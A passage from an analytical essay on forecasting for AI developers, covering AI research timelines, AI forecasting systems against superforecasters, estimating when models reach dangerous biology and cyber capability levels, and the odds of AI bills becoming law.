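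METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either something unlikely had happened or their model was wrong, so they spent part of the update looking for errors in the model.

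They supported the new forecast with several other calculations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods draw on the same few sources about one company, so the agreement adds less support than it seems to. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's wide range, much of the revision will prove unwarranted.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks there is somewhat less than a 50% chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027. He agrees with the direction in which people have revised their forecasts, but argues that many should have done so months earlier, based on what OpenAI and Anthropic had already published. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

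Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI notes that Erdil and Lifland differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, and less over how fast scores will rise. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would therefore not settle their disagreement.

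A median forecast that moves from 2030 to 2027 in a single quarter is hard to plan around. The revision cut the apparent warning by about three years, and Anthropic needed 20 months to build ASL-3. A developer that had scheduled its work around the 2030 median would have had to start at once and might still have been late.

### What a developer itself forecast

Anthropic made an unusually definite forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this testable by listing kinds of work such an AI would have to be able to do, including virtually all AI research by itself. If AI clearly can't do the listed work by the start of July 2027, the forecast will have failed.

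Redwood's writer gave Anthropic's predicted date a 6% chance of being right, mainly because it required much faster progress than past trends implied. The writer also argued that AI could considerably speed up programmers before it had much effect on the overall pace of research. METR's estimate a year later weakens that argument but doesn't show that Anthropic's date is right.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier forecast that AI would write 90% of code between June and September 2025, which Redwood's writer believes did not happen. Todd found AI company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests assuming that what they expect in six months will take between six and 18 months. For a safety team, acting too early on its leaders' forecasts is safer than acting too late, as long as the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm it is meant to prevent.

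### AI systems as forecasters

Developers may soon get many of their forecasts from AI. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems predict future events. Half of the score comes from questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from questions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

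In October 2025, the best model tested on a forecasting benchmark had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. A LEAP survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat the superforecasters on the benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

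In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

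"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi, the test gave a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large would appear 41% of the time if Cassi and the humans were equally accurate. The *p*-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were around 0.15. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead that the test was too weak to detect.

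Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the questions' difficulty, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

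Another concern is that models may copy market forecasts. Good Judgment notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies the market can score well without adding anything, but it would be no help on questions that have no market, including many of a developer's questions about its own models. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also raised the problem of repeated attempts. One observed that if enough systems take the test, one of them will eventually pass by luck.

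Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the superiority of human forecasters, but most of these objections hold whoever makes them. One has aged badly, however. It cited the forecasting platform Metaculus as evidence that top humans still beat AI "by a large margin". Metaculus pits a team of its best forecasters, called Pros, against a team of the best bots on the same new questions, which avoids the problem of an old human baseline. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

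| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the latest gap between Pros and bots was far too small to be significant, though Pros still took the top four individual places. Adding more bots to the bot team made it worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08. A developer that combines AI forecasts should therefore choose good systems before taking their median.

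On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. It also reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI forecasting company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At that price, a developer could update hundreds of forecasts every week and notice a change sooner than with a yearly survey.

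The evidence is thinnest for the forecasts that safety planning needs most. AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years. Developers also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an attack is if they release a model with or without a certain safeguard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but still thought top superforecasters were better, and they were preparing a new test.

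## Forecasting when a model becomes dangerous

A developer that forecasts a test score correctly still has to judge whether a model with that score could help someone do serious harm. In biology, forecasters expected models to reach high test scores years later than they did, but overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.

### From a score to harm

Three steps separate a test score from harm. The model has to perform as well on real tasks as it does on test questions. An attacker has to get useful help from it with the skill and equipment they have. Then the attacker has to carry out the attack without being stopped.

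Errors at these three steps multiply. Suppose the developer's estimate at each step could be off by a factor of two. If all the errors go in the same direction, its estimate of the harm will be too high or too low by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error is a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3).

The Virology Capabilities Test shows how much worse a novice using a model can do than a model by itself. SecureBio, a non-profit, built the test from 322 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models scored 55–61% by themselves, but novices with access to models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of that gap may be due to the novices having older models, but a novice also has to know what to ask and to recognise a wrong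 answer.

The last step is the hardest to measure because large biological attacks are so rare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates it from historical cases and expert judgment. It considers a model that lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also does well in a study of attack planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply roughly two million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many people such an epidemic would kill.

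When companies first set their biological thresholds, they had little evidence on any of these steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing studies and found that they were often speculative or limited in their methods.

### What experts expected in biology

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 78% had doctorates. Participants estimated the overall chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which models had gained some new ability.

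The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two kinds of safeguard in place | 0.4% |

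The first safeguard was to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which was up to developers and their regulators. The second was a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they removed about 90% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). A developer can't count on the full reduction, because it controls only some of these safeguards.

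Most of the experts thought that models would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it already did so in April 2025. A second ability in the study, answering long questions about biological threats well, had probably arrived too. The institute published the study in July 2025, so a developer that relied on its median date would have had no advance warning.

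Taken literally, the experts' forecast implied that they should have raised their risk estimate fivefold after the o3 result, but it is not clear that they would have. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which 77 superforecasters and experts still put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panels and the exact definitions differed. People may have thought of a high score as a sign of general progress that they expected only in the 2030s, and taken it less seriously when it came early and nothing terrible happened. Whatever the reason, people who forecast a certain level of risk if models reach a given score may change their estimate once models reach it.

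### The zone of ambiguity

Quick tests are good at ruling out danger. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses won't be much help to anyone who wants to make one. Once a model passes these tests, they can no longer rule out danger.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices serious help, and that any such model would pass the test. A pass raises the probability of danger to 71% if 10% of harmless models also pass, but only to 22% if 90% do, in which case the developer learns almost nothing from the pass.

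Anthropic described this situation in February 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. This is why it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year because they could not rule out the danger. Participants in AI Digest's survey had put the chance of OpenAI taking this step at only 30%.

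The decision is easy to defend under the cost-loss rule, because a 22% chance of danger would justify a safeguard that cost a tenth of the loss it would avoid. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to take the danger seriously and act too. "We can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for that.

### What the laboratory trial found

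Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the middle of the chain directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

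Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

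The trial is decent evidence against AI having a very large effect in mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

Forecasters were also surprised. The median participant in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Superforecasters came closest, expecting 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%. This is a single noisy result, but expertise in viruses did not seem to help people predict how novices would do. When the forecasters learned the outcome, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models.

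I would not lean on that 7% much, and neither should a developer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that required no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so if the errors were a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial could find a much bigger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the need for hands-on skill is a weak barrier to rely on, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Many people had read the trial as proof that biology depends on hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach.

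With hindsight, Anthropic probably switched on its safeguards before novices could get much out of its models. But the trial's results came out nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, too late to inform that decision. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, reports that it took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quick tests, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. This works for a model that the developer hosts, because the developer can tighten the safeguards later, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

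### Cyber capabilities in 2026

The chain from capability to harm is shorter in cybersecurity. A model can act on a computer by itself, so a test can resemble a real attack much more closely, and an attacker needs less skill to benefit from the model.

OpenAI gave a fairly clear warning in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), which reported that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below "Critical" in its framework. A model at the "High" level can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give real help with a complex intrusion.

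Organizations outside the AI developers were also measuring the trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses METR's time-horizon method to measure the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. The institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also describes a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

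On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which beat all of these trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other.

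Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI explains that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The sceptics' case was stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

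Success in AISI's simulations did not mean the model would succeed against a real target, because the simulated networks had no active defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI found in its first round of tests that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks by itself.

How much warning was there? It depends on which statement counts as the warning and which event as the danger:

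| Warning | Months before Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Months before the Astra announcement (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lists a "Critical" cyber threshold (April 2025) | 12 | 16 |
| AISI estimates an eight-month doubling time (November 2025) | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI plans for "High" in every new model (December 2025) | 4 | 8 |
| AISI estimates a 4.7-month doubling time (February 2026) | 2 | 6 |
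| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0 | 4 |

OpenAI's December statement is probably the fairest starting point for measuring the warning time, since it was public, cited measurements and led to a change of plan. It came about four months before Mythos Preview and eight before Astra. However, OpenAI was warning about the "High" level, and Astra reached the level above it.

Four months is enough time to restrict who can use a model, as Anthropic did. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's new skill at exploiting flaws as one of the main reasons for the limited release. But four months is too short to put anything like ASL-3 in place. A developer that trusted the trend would have expected this level of ability around November 2026. If it had started a ten-month project in January to be ready by then, Mythos-level models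 would have arrived with seven months of work left.

The final warning for Astra was much shorter. OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the decisive test results came in over a few days and that it reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on 3 September, with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Astra was its first "Critical" model, after earlier models it had rated "High".

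### Turning a safety margin into months

A developer can get more warning by setting its alarm below the level it considers dangerous. When a model sets off the alarm, it is not dangerous yet, and the developer uses the remaining time to finish its safeguards. If ability grows exponentially,

time from alarm to danger = *d* × log₂(dangerous level / alarm level)

where *d* is the doubling time. Suppose a developer decides that a cyber horizon of eight hours would be dangerous, and sets the alarm at one hour. The gap is three doublings. Some of that time will be lost, though. If the developer tests every three months, a model could pass the one-hour mark just after a test, and the next round might take a month to run. A new model might also land seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did.

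| Months left for safeguards | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| In theory | 24 | 14 |
| After delays in testing | 20 | 10 |
| After a seven-month jump as well | 13 | 3 |

A safeguard that takes a year to prepare would be ready in time in every case in the first column, but in the second column only if there were no delays and no jump. AISI's estimate moved from the first column to the second in three months, so a margin that looked ample in November could have been too small by February.

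The developer can also work backwards from its lead time. To have 20 months for safeguards after the same delays and the same jump, it needs 31 months in total, or 6.6 doublings at 4.7 months each. The alarm then has to go off at a horizon of about five minutes. AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, so that alarm would already have gone off. A margin this wide no longer works as a forecast, and the developer should start work now, roughly as OpenAI did in December 2025 when it began to plan for "High" in every new model.

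Margins in computing power can be converted into time in the same way. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between a model that sets off the alarm and one that is dangerous. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take about nine months to cover that gap, and about two months to cover the 1.5-fold gap left in the worst case.

All of this assumes that the developer knows the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous. If models become dangerous at two hours rather than eight, the margin shrinks from three doublings to one, a loss of more than nine months at the faster rate. In biology, nobody can say what score on a virology test corresponds to real help for a novice, so it is hard to see how anyone could calculate a margin.

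### When tests understate ability

The main objection to relying on these alarms is that a model may be able to do more than its tests show. AISI, for example, limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, and says that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizon. In the network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI first tested, so a result can become outdated even while the model's name stays the same.

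Human trials have a similar weakness. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to a model. METR notes that users may take a long time to learn to use a model well, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

A test that understates a model's horizon can still measure the trend accurately if it always understates by the same factor. AISI keeps its token limit so that it can compare models over time. If the test always understates the horizon by a factor of four, the developer can correct for this by adding two doublings to its margin, or about nine months at the faster rate. But AISI finds that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, which suggests that the factor is growing. If so, the test underestimates how fast the horizon is growing as well as how long it is.

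A developer is less likely to underestimate a model's capability if it tests the model as a capable attacker would use it, without safeguards and with good tools and a large budget. Even then, a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe. Tests can also overestimate the danger, as they did in biology, where models that matched top virologists on a test made little measurable difference to novices working in a lab.

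## Predicting whether an AI bill becomes law

For a bill in the US Congress to become law, a committee has to approve it, and the House and Senate have to pass the same text. Then the president has to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber have to override a veto. Opponents may still persuade a court to block the law. State legislatures work in much the same way, with a governor in place of the president.

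The chance that a bill becomes law and stays in force is the product of its chances at each gate:

P(law) = P(committee) × P(first chamber | committee) × P(second chamber | first chamber) × P(signature or override | both chambers) × P(survives in court | enacted)

The vertical bar means "given that the bill has passed". The forecaster needs these conditional probabilities because success at one stage is often correlated with success at the next. For example, a bill that wins broad support in the House probably has support in the Senate too.

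The figures below are invented and don't account for the courts, but they multiply to about 4%, which is close to the real rate at which bills in Congress become law.

| Where the bill is | Chance of passing the next gate | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| In committee | 15% | 4% |
| Before the first chamber | 60% | 27% |
| Before the second chamber | 60% | 45% |
| On the president's desk | 75% | 75% |

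Committee approval raises the bill's estimated chance of becoming law almost sevenfold, and each later vote less than doubles it, so a company tracking hundreds of bills should mostly watch the committees. But if the president opposes the bill and it would have only a 10% chance of becoming law after passing both chambers, the estimate starts at about 0.5%.

### How often bills pass

Congress enacted 2,513 of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, or just under 4% (Nay, 2016, *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*). The rate was 4.3% for House bills and 2.5% for Senate bills.

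States pass AI bills more often. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI-related bills in 45 states in 2024, of which 90 (13%) had become law by the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. California's legislature passed 20 of the 30 AI bills that Tech Policy Press tracked that year. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of all the bills he received in 2024, according to CalMatters, so a simple estimate of a new Californian AI bill's chance of becoming law would have been 0.67 × 0.84, or about 56%.

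That is fourteen times the rate in Congress, but it would still be a poor forecast for a bill like SB 1047, because most AI bills deal with narrower matters such as deepfakes and don't face opposition from the industry's largest companies. Veto rates also vary. Newsom vetoed under 8% of bills in 2021, and in 2025 he vetoed three of the 11 AI bills covered in MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. Veto rates also understate a governor's power, because a veto threat can stop a bill before it reaches the governor's desk, as happened to a broad AI bill in Connecticut in 2024.

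Forecasters can easily forget that a court may block an AI law after it is signed. By early October 2024, a federal judge had blocked enforcement of a California law on political deepfakes that Governor Newsom had signed only weeks before.

### Statistical models of passage

A model that predicts failure for every bill in Congress is right 96% of the time but can't identify the bills that will become law. Nay therefore scored the probabilities his model assigned rather than its yes-or-no accuracy. He trained the model on past Congresses, used it to forecast every bill in the next one, and repeated this for seven Congresses.

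The model used a bill's text and its context. A language model compared the text sentence by sentence with bills that had passed and bills that had failed. The context included the sponsor's party and seniority, the number of cosponsors, the subject and the month of introduction. Having a sponsor in the majority party raised a bill's chances considerably.

| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
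|---|---|---|
| Past passage rate for the chamber | 0.035 | – |
| Model, with the bill as introduced | 0.029 | 17% |
| Model, with the latest version of the bill | 0.021 | 40% |

The 40% is less impressive than it looks because it comes partly from bills that had already advanced. Of all the bills, 87% never progressed and so never changed after introduction, which makes a later version itself a sign of success. The 17% figure is more relevant to a company that wants an early warning.

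Nay's forecast for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, rose from 23% to 60% as the text advanced. The 23% was for the bill's original text, a short measure on housing taxes for members of the armed forces, which Congress later replaced with 906 pages of health law. Nay's model counts a bill as a failure if it dies, even when its provisions become law inside another bill. A developer cares about the provisions, so it should also search large unrelated bills for them.

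Failures are also easier to predict than enactments for bills in Kenya's parliament. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) reports F1 scores of 0.86 for failures and 0.41 for enactments. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms.

Modern language models raise a new problem because their training data may already include a bill's outcome. *Large Language Models* (2024) describes researchers asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether 10,000 random congressional bills would pass, once in plain terms and once with an instruction to ignore anything from after the bill's introduction. An instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, so a clean test needs bills introduced after the model was trained.

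*Political Actor Agent* (2024) predicts votes by having language models play individual legislators, including how they influence one another. It reports high accuracy, and the method suits newly elected members, who have no voting record for an ordinary model to learn from. However, only a small share of bills come to a vote, and the method can't help predict which ones will get out of committee, where most fail.

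### The market on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 passed its last Assembly committee by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August 2024, the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy. The outcome then depended on Governor Newsom, as thezvi had already noted that August in *AI #78*, adding that the legislature never overrides a veto and that Newsom had not revealed his intentions.

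Forecasters disagreed about how much weight to put on the base rate. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion among people who followed the bill, one participant asked why the odds of a veto were near 50% when Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. Others replied that this bill was unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had come out against it, and one participant believed she had never before opposed a state bill by a Californian Democrat. Newsom also had national ambitions and more to lose than the legislators did. Two participants put the chance of a veto at 60% and 80%.

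By 20 September, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave Governor Newsom a 77% chance of vetoing SB 1047, a 17% chance of signing it and a 6% chance of letting it become law without his signature (Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

| Forecast after the legislature passed the bill | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
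|---|---|---|
| General veto rate | 85% | 0.72 |
| Odds quoted in the online discussion | About 50% | 0.25 |
| Manifold's main market, 20 September | 26% | 0.07 |
| Manifold's copy of a Metaculus question, 20 September | 23% | 0.05 |

The traders did much better than the base rate. To move from that 15% chance of a veto to 77%, a forecaster needs evidence about 19 times as likely for a bill the governor will veto as for one he will sign. Pelosi's statement and the industry's lobbying might together be that strong. Newsom had also warned publicly that the bill could have a "chilling effect", as thezvi recalls. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the legislature. That is a bad sign for any sponsor, but mostly insiders could see it.

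Later forecasts are not very informative. The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) was 1%, from 118 forecasters, but the news was already out by then. On Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, a trader remarked that someone close to the governor had leaked the decision to the press. A company that had waited for certainty would have learned the outcome at about the same time as everyone else.

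Under the cost-loss rule, a company whose preparations cost a tenth of the loss they would avoid should prepare whenever the bill has more than a 10% chance of becoming law. Such a company should still have been preparing on 20 September, when the chance was 26%.

Traders did worse on SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47% in June 2025 and 52% in mid-September, about two weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Only 17 people had traded on it. Polymarket's SB 1047 market, which used real money, had 519 traders and $554,000 in volume, according to the tracking site Struct. The SB 53 price was no use to anyone planning ahead, though two bills can't prove that more traders make a better forecast.

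Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 was a poor guide to the bill that followed. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, but the law he signed a year later also targeted only developers of the largest models. Thezvi did not believe this objection was the real reason for the veto.

### Federal AI law before 2026

At the end of 2024, Chow (2024), in *Why Congress May Finally Take on AI in 2025*, expected Congress to try to limit some of AI's harms, but thought it would be difficult. Traders also thought a law was unlikely. In spring 2025, they priced a Yes at about 25 cents, implying a 25% chance, in *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*, a market on the real-money exchange Kalshi. The price was 6 cents in November, according to Quiver Quantitative, and later fell to 1 cent on Robinhood. No such law passed.

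Most of that price drop required no news, because the bill had less time left to pass. If a bill is equally likely to pass in any month, a 25% chance over eight months shrinks to about 5% when six weeks are left. A company would have been wrong to conclude from the drop alone that Congress had lost interest in AI.

Metaculus users gave a federal AI bill a 1% chance of becoming law in October 2025, and the final forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* was also 1%.

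All these questions nearly led to disputes over wording. On 19 May 2025 the president signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. This federal law mentions AI and affects what people may do with AI products, but the exchange ruled that it did not count because the question was about restrictions on language models. RAND's question required binding rules on AI systems or their development. Anyone who uses such a price should read the rules first, since "AI regulation" may mean something narrower than the company's lawyers have in mind.

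Traders thought AI regulation was more likely to become law in 2026. The Kalshi price for that year was 32% in March (Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*) and 17% in early June (ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*). By early December Congress had not passed such a law.

### Attempts to bar state AI laws

In 2025 congressional Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large tax and spending bill, which the House passed. But in June the Republican chairman of the responsible House committee said the ban was unlikely to pass in its existing form, according to CBN's *AI Is a Different Beast. It's Not Human*. CBN also said a Senate rule could be an obstacle, because everything in such a bill must relate to the budget. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In this case, the doubts of the ban's own supporters were a better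 guide to the outcome than the House vote.

The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that does not ban such laws but tells the Justice Department to challenge them in court. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* grades the prediction as partly resolved, with the Supreme Court part still open. The order lowers the chance that a state law survives in court, but it doesn't change what a developer has to do in the meantime.

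In April 2026, Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* forecast an intensified campaign in Congress to override state laws before the November elections. That forecast is too vague to score, and it predicts a campaign rather than the passage of a law. State legislatures kept working on AI bills regardless. More than 1,000 AI-related bills had been pending when the Senate killed the proposed ban on state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *States push ahead on AI regulation as Congress falters*.

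### Whether to trust the prices

There are far too few resolved questions about AI laws to measure calibration. Several of them also concern the same event, so the five sites that all correctly gave a federal law a low chance in 2025 provide only one data point.

The closest thing to a large sample is an analysis in Asterisk (2026) of 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, of which 1,710 concerned policy. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Accuracy improved until early 2025, then stopped improving. The writer runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with prediction markets, but has long supported them and built one for Google.

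Prediction markets on AI law are thinly traded. The median policy market in 2025 had about $30,000 of trading. The Kalshi market on a 2026 AI law had $7,100 in total by June, and $31 on the day that ClearMarket recorded. Polymarket's version once fell seven points to 23 cents on a reported volume of $151.51 (Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*). One person with a few hundred dollars could cause a move like that for any reason.

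Some people bet for reasons unrelated to forecasting. One of the largest bettors against SB 1047 on Manifold explained that the position was mostly an "emotional hedge", in which a supporter of the bill bets on its defeat so that a veto at least brings some winnings. Other traders would correct the price in a busy market, but in a thinly traded one the profit may be too small to be worth the trouble.

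### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterm elections, in which many candidates campaigned on AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races still uncalled. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

Democratic majorities in both chambers don't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate, so Democrats need at least five Republicans. President Trump can veto any bill that passes until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. Bills that haven't passed also expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors have to reintroduce them and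 start the process again.

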